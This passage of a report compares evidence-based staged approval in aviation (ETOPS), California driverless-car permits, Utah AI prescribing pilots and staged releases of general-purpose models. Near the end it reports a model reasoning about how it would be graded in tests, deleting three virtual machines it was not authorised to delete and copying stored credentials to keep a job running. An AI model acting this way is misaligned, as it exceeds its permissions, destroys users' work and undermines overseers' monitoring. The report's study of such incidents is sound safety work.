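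Regulators have responded to these limits in different ways. Western civil aviation authorities check that developers followed good practice, rather than asking for statistical proof that the software meets the one-in-a-billion figure. UK nuclear guidance, as Littlewood and Strigini described it in 1993, set one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability that could be assumed for safety-critical software. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from other safety systems. The retailer's 20-dollar limit takes the same approach by capping the loss from a wrong payment, whether or not the agent is reliable.

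### Counting one engine to predict two

A *precursor* is a fairly common, less harmful event whose frequency indicates the risk of a rare disaster. In ETOPS, the shutdown of one engine is the precursor to the loss of both.

A simplified model shows how the two are connected. Suppose each engine has a chance r of shutting down in any hour, and the aircraft is always T hours from an airport. The chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is about 2r. The other engine must then run for T hours, and the chance that it stops in that time is about rT. If the two failures are independent, the chance of losing both is the product of these figures:

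2r × rT = 2r²T per flight-hour

For a 180-minute diversion, the ETOPS limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours gives r = 0.00002 and T = 3. The result is 2.4 × 10⁻⁹, or about one double failure in 417 million flight-hours. Aircraft spend only part of a flight at the maximum distance from an airport, so this probably overstates the risk from independent failures.

Defense Daily quotes a higher figure, 1.92 × 10⁻⁸, from the statistical expert Pierre Sprey for the same shutdown rate and diversion time. This is exactly eight times the hourly figure, which is what the model would give for an eight-hour flight, but Defense Daily states the chance in terms of hours of engine operation.

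Counting the precursor makes the evidence much easier to collect. To show a double-failure rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ directly, airlines would need 1.25 billion flight-hours without one. They can show a shutdown rate of 0.02 with the same confidence after 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

The FAA accepts weaker evidence than that. A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours has a rate of exactly 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but its 95% upper bound is 0.042. Because the model squares the shutdown rate, the risk of a double failure could be more than four times the intended level. The duty to find and fix the cause of each shutdown makes up for some of this uncertainty.

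The model also helps explain why the FAA chose a single limit of 0.01 for the longest routes. At that rate, the chance of a double failure with a ten-hour diversion is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. This is lower than the chance with a three-hour diversion at a rate of 0.02, which the FAA already allowed.

### When one cause stops both engines

These calculations assume that the two engines fail for unrelated reasons. In 1983, according to the FAA, a twin-engine airliner landed without power at a North American airport because it had taken off with too little fuel. In 2001, an Air Transat aircraft lost its fuel through a leak and glided to the Azores. In each case, running out of fuel stopped both engines, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

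Such causes can be very rare and still account for most of the risk. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours for each engine, a twin-engine aircraft has about four shutdowns in 100,000 flight-hours. If one shutdown in 10,000 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, this would add 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the hourly risk, which is more than the risk from independent failures. Observing 10,000 shutdowns would take about 500 million engine-hours, so airlines could operate for many years without learning that the shared cause existed.

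A European Patent Office document describes software that calculates the risk for a particular ETOPS flight, and this calculation too covers only a "dual independent engine shutdown." The FAA deals with shared causes of engine shutdown separately, through its rules on low-fuel warnings and on maintaining both engines at once.

Thousands of copies of the refund agent would have much more in common than two engines do. Engines wear out separately. Software doesn't wear out; as Butler and Finelli explain, its faults are present from the beginning, and it fails when an input triggers one. A forged receipt that deceives one copy of the agent will probably deceive the others, and a fraudster could send it to all of them on the same afternoon.

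Programs tend to fail together even when they have different authors, an advantage that copies of a single model lack. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if they had failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

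This weakens the case for using a second copy of the agent to check the first. Suppose each copy misses one false claim in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one in a million. If they miss the same claims, one in 1,000 still gets through.

Ordinary testing may not reveal whether programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A tester could run them for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that they were independent. The tester would then underestimate the rate of joint failures about a thousandfold.

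Identical copies make it easier to measure the average incident rate, because a regulator can pool requests from every copy without worrying that some copies are worse than others. But a low average rate gives little protection when a new kind of fraud reaches every copy at once.

To use a precursor for AI, a regulator would need a second safeguard that fails for different reasons than the model does. At the 20-dollar stage, the employee who checks each decision is a better candidate than another copy of the model. The retailer could estimate the rate of uncaught errors by multiplying the agent's error rate by the share of its errors that the employee misses. This estimate would be too low if the most convincing false claims deceived people as well as the agent.

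### Approving a limited amount of further use

Bishop and colleagues propose a way to expand the use of a system without first proving that its failure rate is extremely low. They calculate the chance that it will complete a certain amount of further use without a mishap, their term for whatever harmful event the assessor wants to avoid. A regulator can then limit further use to an amount that keeps the risk of a mishap acceptable.

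The method assumes that every use carries the same unknown chance of a mishap and that one use does not affect another. It also assumes that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, and that there have been no mishaps so far. Before service begins, the assessor supplies one number, P, the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.

This is a form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Normally the assessor must also say how likely each possible mishap rate is if the system does have a fault. Few people could justify such a detailed belief. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead uses the least favourable belief consistent with what the assessor can justify. Here, the assessor has to justify only P.

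After n clean uses, the chance of m more is:

[P + (1 − P) × A] / [P + (1 − P) × B]

B is the average chance that a faulty system would complete the first n uses without a mishap, and A is the average chance that it would complete all n + m. Nobody knows A or B, so the method finds the values that give the lowest answer.

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the system has no relevant fault and wants to know the chance of another n clean uses. If a faulty system has a chance x of completing n uses, it has a chance x² of completing 2n. The formula becomes:

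(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The formula gives its lowest value, 0.974, at x ≈ 0.487, where a faulty system has about an even chance of getting through the first n uses without a mishap. The value is higher when x is close to 0, because the first n uses would almost certainly have exposed such a serious fault, and when x is close to 1, because such a mild fault would probably cause no mishap in the next n uses either. Spreading the remaining 10% of belief over several mishap rates cannot produce a lower value.

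So n clean uses give at least about a 97.4% chance of n more clean uses. In this case the minimum simplifies to 2√P/(1 + √P), which matches the values Bishop and colleagues published. For 5n further clean uses, x⁶ replaces x² and the minimum is 94%, also matching their figure.

The table, adapted from theirs, gives the prior confidence that an assessor would need for different amounts of further use.

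| Further use, relative to clean use so far | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% as much | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |
| 20% as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who is only 7% confident that the system has no relevant fault can approve a small extension. But an assessor who wants to approve 100 times as much use as the record covers must already be almost as confident as the claim requires, because the clean record adds very little confidence.

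### The confidence horizon and a growing fleet

The *confidence horizon* is how much more a system can be used while the chance of a mishap stays below an accepted level. If an assessor has 92% prior confidence and accepts a 5% chance of a mishap, the horizon is five times the use so far without a mishap. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without a mishap justify another ten months of use.

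A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner than one of constant size. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. When the horizon is k times past use, a fleet that has operated for t years can continue for another (√(k + 1) − 1) × t years. For k = 5, one clean year therefore justifies about 1.45 more years instead of five.

Faster production shortens the horizon again. In one example, a fleet that has grown steadily for five years has a horizon of 7.2 years. The horizon falls to 5.8 years if the factory doubles its output and to 4.5 years if it quadruples it. After quadrupling, the horizon takes about three more clean years to recover.

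Bishop and colleagues also show how a manufacturer could reduce this effect by expanding in stages. In their example, five vehicles built for a controlled site such as a mine operate for 24 months without a mishap. They accumulate 120 vehicle-months, which justify 600 more, enough for the same five vehicles to operate for another ten years. If the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, so the regulator has more time to respond to what it learns.

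For cars on public roads, nobody could justify much confidence that the mishap rate is exactly zero. Bishop and colleagues therefore consider an assessor who is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one per 100 million kilometres. This is close enough to zero for a short trial, because at that rate a hundred vehicle-months of 10,000 kilometres each would carry about a 1% risk of an accident, well below the 10% the assessor accepts.

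With those figures, the horizon is three times past use. The developer could run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After those 13 clean vehicle-months, it could run the nine cars for another 4.3 months.

This shortcut stops working as use grows. If the assessor starts out believing only that the mishap rate is below one in 1,000, the method will keep treating it as one in 1,000, even after a billion uses without a mishap. To use a lower rate, the assessor needs separate evidence for it, such as more extensive simulation.

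### What an assessor could believe about an AI system

The method gives a useful answer only if someone can justify the prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues think this is plausible for a simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes when a vehicle approaches a fixed obstacle too quickly. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be ordinary software that blocks any payment above the limit. An engineer could inspect it, test it thoroughly and perhaps justify 90% confidence that it has no relevant fault.

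It would be much harder to defend 90% confidence that the model itself will never approve a false claim. The agent already makes about three incidents per 10,000 requests, so the method does not apply to its ordinary errors. It could apply to a much more serious event, such as the agent sending customers' card details to a stranger. But the assessor would have to base P on pre-release tests, and doubts about those tests are one reason for requiring a service record. The developer also has a commercial reason to choose a high value for P, so someone else should choose it.

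Even a system that meets its target will eventually have a mishap if its true rate is above zero. A system that exactly meets a target of one mishap in 100 million kilometres has about a 10% chance of a mishap in the first 10 million kilometres, and a 50% chance by 70 million. Under this method, a single mishap reduces confidence in the system to zero. That is reasonable early in a trial, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but a large fleet would need a different method.

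A version change also breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. Bishop and colleagues suggest that an older version's record could still count if the developer can show that the change did not make the system less safe.

### Different failures and lucky streaks

Once failures occur, a regulator needs to know what kind they were. The refund agent can pay a false claim or refuse a valid one, and the retailer's figure of 12 incidents combines the two. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied how much this missing detail matters. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should.

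They found that taking the type of failure into account makes no difference as long as the monitor has no failures. In one of their cases, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who ignores the type of failure then needs about 10 billion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who considers it needs about 10 trillion.

No amount of clean use is enough if the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way, because even one such failure would then be strong evidence that the monitor is bad. An assessor who has only the total should therefore repeat the calculation for every possible split between the two types and use the least favourable result. Recording the type of each incident from the start would be easier for the retailer.

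Failures can also come in clusters. A driverless car may make several mistakes in a row after the weather changes, and a long run without failures may mean only that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for doubt about whether trials are independent. They found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, favourable evidence will eventually reduce that confidence. In some cases, a record with no failures gives less confidence than one with a few.

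Salako and Muhammad found the same reversal in their own model and explained how it can happen. At first, each clean decision makes it more likely that the monitor is reliable. But if conditions tend to persist, even an unreliable monitor can produce a very long clean run. As the run gets longer, a period of benign conditions becomes the least favourable explanation for it, and the confidence the assessor can guarantee falls towards zero. The decline starts later when the assessor has stronger grounds for believing the trials are independent.

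A scheme can provide some of those grounds by requiring the record to cover varied conditions as well as many requests. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer record to predict winter performance. For the refund agent, 40,000 requests from one quiet month would be weaker evidence than 40,000 spread over a year, including the Christmas returns.

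## Staged permits for driverless cars and AI prescribing

California lets companies put driverless cars on the road in stages, and Utah has begun to do the same with AI systems that renew or write prescriptions. These are the nearest AI equivalents of ETOPS. Both states specify how many miles a company's cars must drive, or how many patients its AI must serve, before people supervise the system less closely. But neither California's driving rules nor Utah's agreement on prescription renewals sets a maximum incident rate, as the FAA does for engine shutdowns.

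### California's driving permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment, which means use on public roads outside a testing programme. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary of the current rules, companies must obtain these permits in order.

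California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows a company to start testing with a driver before its vehicles have driven any miles on public roads. The company must first test the vehicles under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. It must also be able to pay $5 million in damages and must list the software version in each vehicle. During road tests, a driver sits ready to take over, and the company may not charge passengers. The testing permit lasts two years and is renewable.

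For every permit, the company must submit a description of its *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The DMV may ask outside experts to help review it.

After testing with a driver, the company must complete a further 50,000 miles under a driverless testing permit before deployment, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The minimum depends on the type of vehicle.

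| Vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without a driver | Miles to expand a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed, up to 25 mph | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other light vehicles | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy-duty trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A truck maker can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if it gives California the same reports. If a car's system still needs a person ready to take over, its maker can skip driverless testing and deploy the car after 50,000 miles with a test driver.

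Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant for driverless deployment must report its collisions, certain braking events and *immobilisations* over the previous 12 months. In an immobilisation, the car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The DMV could calculate an incident rate from these reports and the applicant's miles, but the rules don't set a maximum rate.

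Instead, the DMV must approve a complete application once it is satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury." Covington points out that the rules do not define unreasonable risk, so the DMV can treat a scraped bumper differently from an injured pedestrian, which it could not do with a single limit on all collisions. But a company cannot tell in advance what record will be good enough, and an outsider cannot easily check whether the DMV held two companies to the same standard.

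### What 50,000 miles can show

A hundred cars that each drove 50 miles a day would complete 50,000 miles in ten days. If they had no collisions, the 3/n bound would put their collision rate at no more than about one per 17,000 miles, with 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a collision about every 17 months. To show that the cars cause no more deaths than average US drivers, the company would need 275 million miles without a death, which is 5,500 times the driverless minimum of 50,000 miles.

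The minimum is therefore too small to show that a driverless car is safe, so most of the argument for safety has to come from the safety case. But it is large enough to test for more frequent problems. A company with at most one immobilisation in 50,000 miles could show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below one per 10,000 miles. The DMV could set a limit of that kind without requiring more driving, but it would first need evidence that cars with few immobilisations also have fewer serious crashes. That connection is much less clear than the one between engine shutdowns and the loss of both engines.

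The required miles must cover the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the company intends the car to drive, such as particular roads, weather and times of day. This makes the record more relevant than a record of the same number of miles on easy roads. In the stage with a test driver, though, the collision record reflects the driver's corrections as well as the car's performance.

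### What counts as an expansion

Once a company has a deployment permit, it must apply again before making any of seven changes:

- moving to a different level of automation
- using a new type of road
- raising the top speed by more than 15 mph
- entering a new area
- removing a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- adding a make or model of vehicle
- changing the days or hours of operation

The company must submit an updated safety case and, for an ordinary light vehicle, drive another 25,000 miles under a testing permit. The mileage is the same whether the company wants to add two hours of evening service or start using freeways. A regulator following ETOPS more closely would require stronger evidence for the riskier change.

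A larger fleet is not on the list, so a company could go from 100 cars to 3,000 in the same area without this review, although it would have about 30 times as many incidents if the rate per car stayed the same. The DMV treats fleet size as a safety matter when something goes wrong. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can restrict a company's fleet size as well as the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars operate.

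New driving software is not on the list either, unless it brings one of the seven changes. The rules define an expansion mainly by where and when the car drives, so a company can replace much of its driving software and keep its permit.

### Permission to carry passengers

To run a robotaxi service, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. In 2018, the commission created pilot programmes in which passengers ride free. The commission's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) added permits that let companies charge fares, with or without a driver in the car.

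To start a paid service, a company files a request, called an advice letter, with the California Public Utilities Commission. Staff analyse the request and draft a resolution, which the commissioners approve or reject. Staff can handle some later requests themselves, and in August 2026 they approved one from Waymo, the robotaxi company (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

A company can be at different stages with the two agencies. Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service* reports that Nuro, which develops self-driving systems, has the DMV's permission to test without a driver, but its pilot permit from the commission requires a driver on passenger rides. Five companies, including Nuro, have this combination. Nuro began road tests for its planned robotaxi service, with safety drivers, in December 2025, and selected employees of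 its partner Uber began trying the service in April 2026.

The commission also collects a service record. The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement* lists a 2024 decision that expanded companies' reports to cover incidents and stoppages. The commission said in 2020 that it would evaluate the companies' data in a later review of its rules, and it opened a new rulemaking in August 2025. The experience of several companies informs the rules for all of them, whereas under ETOPS the record of one combination of aircraft and engine helps determine how far that combination may fly.

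US federal requirements also apply to these cars. The company certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, or obtains an exemption, and reports crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A safety defect found in service can lead to a recall, but none of the federal requirements California refers to grants a company wider permission for a good record.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

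Utah's AI office grants permission through a "regulatory mitigation agreement", in which the state relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant an agreement only with the agency that regulates the industry. For prescribing, that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing.

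In October 2026, Utah approved an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

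As Bruce describes them, these steps depend on the number of patients, not on how many mistakes the physicians find. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves Nolla's methods and safety protocols to an attached proposal, Schedule B, so any required error rate would belong there. All parties must sign any change to the proposal.

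The agreement also provides for statistical validation, with outside auditors vetted by the office. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is using outside evaluators for its new pilots. An evaluator who doesn't work for Nolla would have less reason to overlook a bad result. This independence is useful even without a written threshold, but the state would still have to decide how to respond to a bad result.

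Utah may go further and eventually let the three pilots it approved in October provide care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah signed an earlier agreement in October 2025 with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. That agreement sets out the conditions for starting each stage more clearly. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start or change a treatment.

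The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system checks a prescription database and asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It cannot renew controlled substances. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a physician.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The signed agreement refers only to the first 250 patients, but *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, describes the initial review as covering the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger requirement.

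Doctronic must measure how often the system approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later, it also measures how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. But the agreement sets no required level for any of these figures. If physicians had disagreed with the system about 50 of the first 250 patients, the system would still move to the next stage under the written protocol.

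The AI office can require further safeguards, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But someone has to notice poor results and act on them, whereas an evidence-based gate would hold the system back by default.

The state could tell Doctronic before the pilot starts that it must meet a threshold, without making the pilot longer. If the state allowed at most 6 disagreements in the first 250 patients, it could be 95% confident that the underlying disagreement rate was below 5%. It might choose a different figure for disagreements that could seriously harm someone.

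Doctronic's record counts the system's original decisions, before any correction. However, the agreement does not require the reviewing physicians to be independent of Doctronic, and a physician who has just seen the system's recommendation may be inclined to agree with it.

Doctronic supported its proposal with a study, co-written by its chief executive, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in all but 4 cases (99.2% agreement), which puts the 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate at about 1.8%. The study is only indirect evidence for the Utah pilot, which covers prescription renewals rather than urgent care.

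In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Doctronic's protocol provides for sharing its benchmark results with the board, but the board is not a party to the agreement.

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

The table gives the upper bound on the error rate when physicians find no harmful errors. The last column gives the chance of finding none if the system makes a harmful error with one patient in 1,000.

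| Patients without a harmful error | 95% upper bound | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, when Nolla's advance approval ends | 3% | 90% |
| 250, when Doctronic's advance review ends | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500, when Nolla's full review ends | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250, when Doctronic's full review ends | 0.24% | 29% |

Even after 500 patients without an error, Nolla's system could still have a harmful error rate of 6 in 1,000 patients. At that rate, it would make about 60 harmful errors in treating 10,000 people. Whether this is acceptable depends on how serious the errors could be. Nolla's system can only choose from a few skin treatments, so most of its mistakes would probably cause limited harm, much as the 20-dollar limit caps the cost of a wrong refund.

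Doctronic's system covers more than 170 drugs, from hay fever tablets to the blood thinner rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one prescription, physicians would see fewer than two cases per drug on average. They could learn whether the system reads labels and asks sensible questions, but very little about how it handles any particular medicine. A stage limited to low-risk drugs would let the state check the system's general competence before the system renewed more dangerous ones.

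After the first 1,250 patients, physicians check only a sample of renewals, so evidence builds up slowly. At 1,000 renewals a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one error a month. Physicians would find one every 20 months on average if they checked 5% of renewals, and one every 10 months if they checked 10%. Complaints from patients and pharmacists might reveal a problem sooner, and Doctronic must report any harm it learns about. But a patient whose condition slowly gets worse may not connect it with a renewal several months earlier.

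### Comparison with ETOPS

All these schemes require a system to complete some supervised use before it gets wider permission. ETOPS is the only one with a published limit on the incident rate, and it also requires the manufacturer to find and fix the causes of failures.

| Scheme | Evidence from use | Threshold | Who decides | What the permission covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETOPS | Usually 250,000 engine-hours in the world fleet, plus the airline's own experience | At most 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on the diversion time | FAA | A maximum diversion time for one airframe-engine combination, with separate approval for the airline |
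| California driving permits | For most light vehicles, 50,000 miles with a driver and 50,000 without, plus a record of collisions and other events | No "unreasonable risk," which the rules do not define | DMV | Specified vehicles, roads, areas, speeds, conditions and hours |
| California passenger permits | Incident and stoppage reports, which also inform the commission's rules | The commission's judgement of each request | Commissioners, or staff for some later requests | Free or paid rides, with or without a driver |
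| Nolla, acne prescriptions | Physician review of every decision for the first 500 patients, with advance approval for the first 100 | Patient numbers, in Bruce's account | Utah's AI office and licensing division approve the plan | First prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments |
| Doctronic, renewals | Physician review of every decision for the first 1,250 patients, with advance review for the first 250 | Patient numbers only | Utah's AI office and licensing division approve the plan; later stages need no new decision | Renewals of listed drugs that a clinician has already prescribed |

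## How general-purpose models are released in stages today

Developers of general-purpose models often give a new model to a small group first and widen access later. In the main releases of 2026, they based that decision mostly on test results and the safeguards around the model. They also collected evidence from real use, but did not announce a maximum incident rate for wider access.

### GPT-2 in four steps

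In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user types. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. OpenAI worried that people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

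Between these steps, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." It also cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

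The misuse record was weak evidence. Each release was a larger model, so OpenAI had only seen how people used smaller models than the one it was about to release. People also ran GPT-2 on their own computers, where OpenAI could not count how often they used it. Spammers who got good results had no reason to discuss them on a forum. Waiting also became less useful in August, when two computer scientists from Brown University published their own replica of the full model.

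### The June 2026 executive order

The leading US developers now run their best models on servers they control, where they can log requests and cut off a user. The federal government has also become involved in deciding who gets access first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test new models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

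On June 2, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on the release of the most capable models. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models." The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance.

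The order therefore describes three stages of release, first to government testers, then to trusted partners and finally to everyone else. But it sets no condition for moving from one stage to the next, and it does not require anyone to review what happened while the trusted partners used the model. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the resulting framework as "built behind closed doors." Secrecy has a plausible purpose, since a public benchmark could show attackers which models to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treated two developers alike.

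### Thirteen days of limited access to GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this process before the framework was ready. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, referring to a powerful Anthropic model.

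The limited preview began on June 26. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, from The Next Web, reports that about 20 partners took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information). OpenAI's public wording was milder. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government.

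OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards would stop misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their work. It published no figures on either question. It also objected to long-term use of this kind of government process, arguing that the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

OpenAI began expanding the preview globally on July 7, as 9to5Mac reported, and released the model broadly two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The broad release followed more testing by CAISI and more meetings between OpenAI and officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who described the outcome as a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted." If the source is right, the release needed government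 approval, but the government published no standard for granting it.

The evidence OpenAI cited at general release also came mainly from tests. According to IT Brief UK, it included automated attacks against the safeguards, which used about 700,000 hours of processor time, and the finding that the model had not crossed OpenAI's highest risk threshold in cybersecurity or biology.

Yet 20 partners could have produced a useful service record in 13 days. If each had sent 10,000 requests a day, OpenAI would have had a record of 2.6 million requests. If none had led to a particular kind of incident, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that the rate for these users was below about 1.2 per million. OpenAI could have learned much more from such a record about mistakes the model makes by itself, such as deleting the wrong files, than about misuse, because trusted partners are the people least likely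 to attempt it.

### Forecasting incidents from old conversations

OpenAI estimated incident rates for GPT-5.6 with a method that falls somewhere between a test and a service record. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes the procedure. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Software then checked the new replies for content that breaks OpenAI's rules.

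From this, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 50 to 70 per 100,000 and unacceptable replies about mental health to fall from 30 to 20. To check the method, it ran GPT-5.5 through the same procedure and compared the results with what the model had done in service. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. An error of that size would put Sol's harassment rate between about 7 and 10 per 100,000.

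The method also reduces the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. On a set of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends, Sol reasoned more often than GPT-5.5 about how it would be graded, but it almost never did so in the replayed conversations. The method replaces only the last reply, however, so it cannot show how a conversation would have continued. People may also ask a stronger model for things they never asked of the old one.

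OpenAI ran a similar simulation for agents that write software, using its own employees' work. OpenAI grades unwanted behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. The simulation predicted that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored employees' use of Sol, it found increases of similar size.

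In one case, an employee authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers on a server. Sol could not find them, so it deleted three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another case, it searched for stored login credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running.

This is a service record in most respects. OpenAI had a written definition of the event, a way to detect it and a comparison with the previous model. The new model did worse, but OpenAI considered the absolute rates low, advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks, and released the model. The decision may have been sensible, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have changed it.

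### One model, two kinds of access

At Anthropic, the stage depends instead on the customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) announced two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

For most work, Fable and Mythos are almost identical. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a set of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

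Vetting customers resembles the part of ETOPS in which the FAA approves the airline as well as the aircraft. A model that is acceptable for a hospital's security team to use may not be acceptable for a stranger. But the FAA normally also wants an airline to fly the aircraft for a year before it gets longer routes, while Anthropic describes its condition only as vetting.

Access to the Mythos models has widened in several steps. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. In June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, it expanded the programme from about 50 organisations. Anthropic says it added roughly 150 more, in more than fifteen countries. The product page gives no incident rate for this expansion or any later one, though Anthropic may well have learned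 enough from the first 50 organisations to feel comfortable adding the rest.

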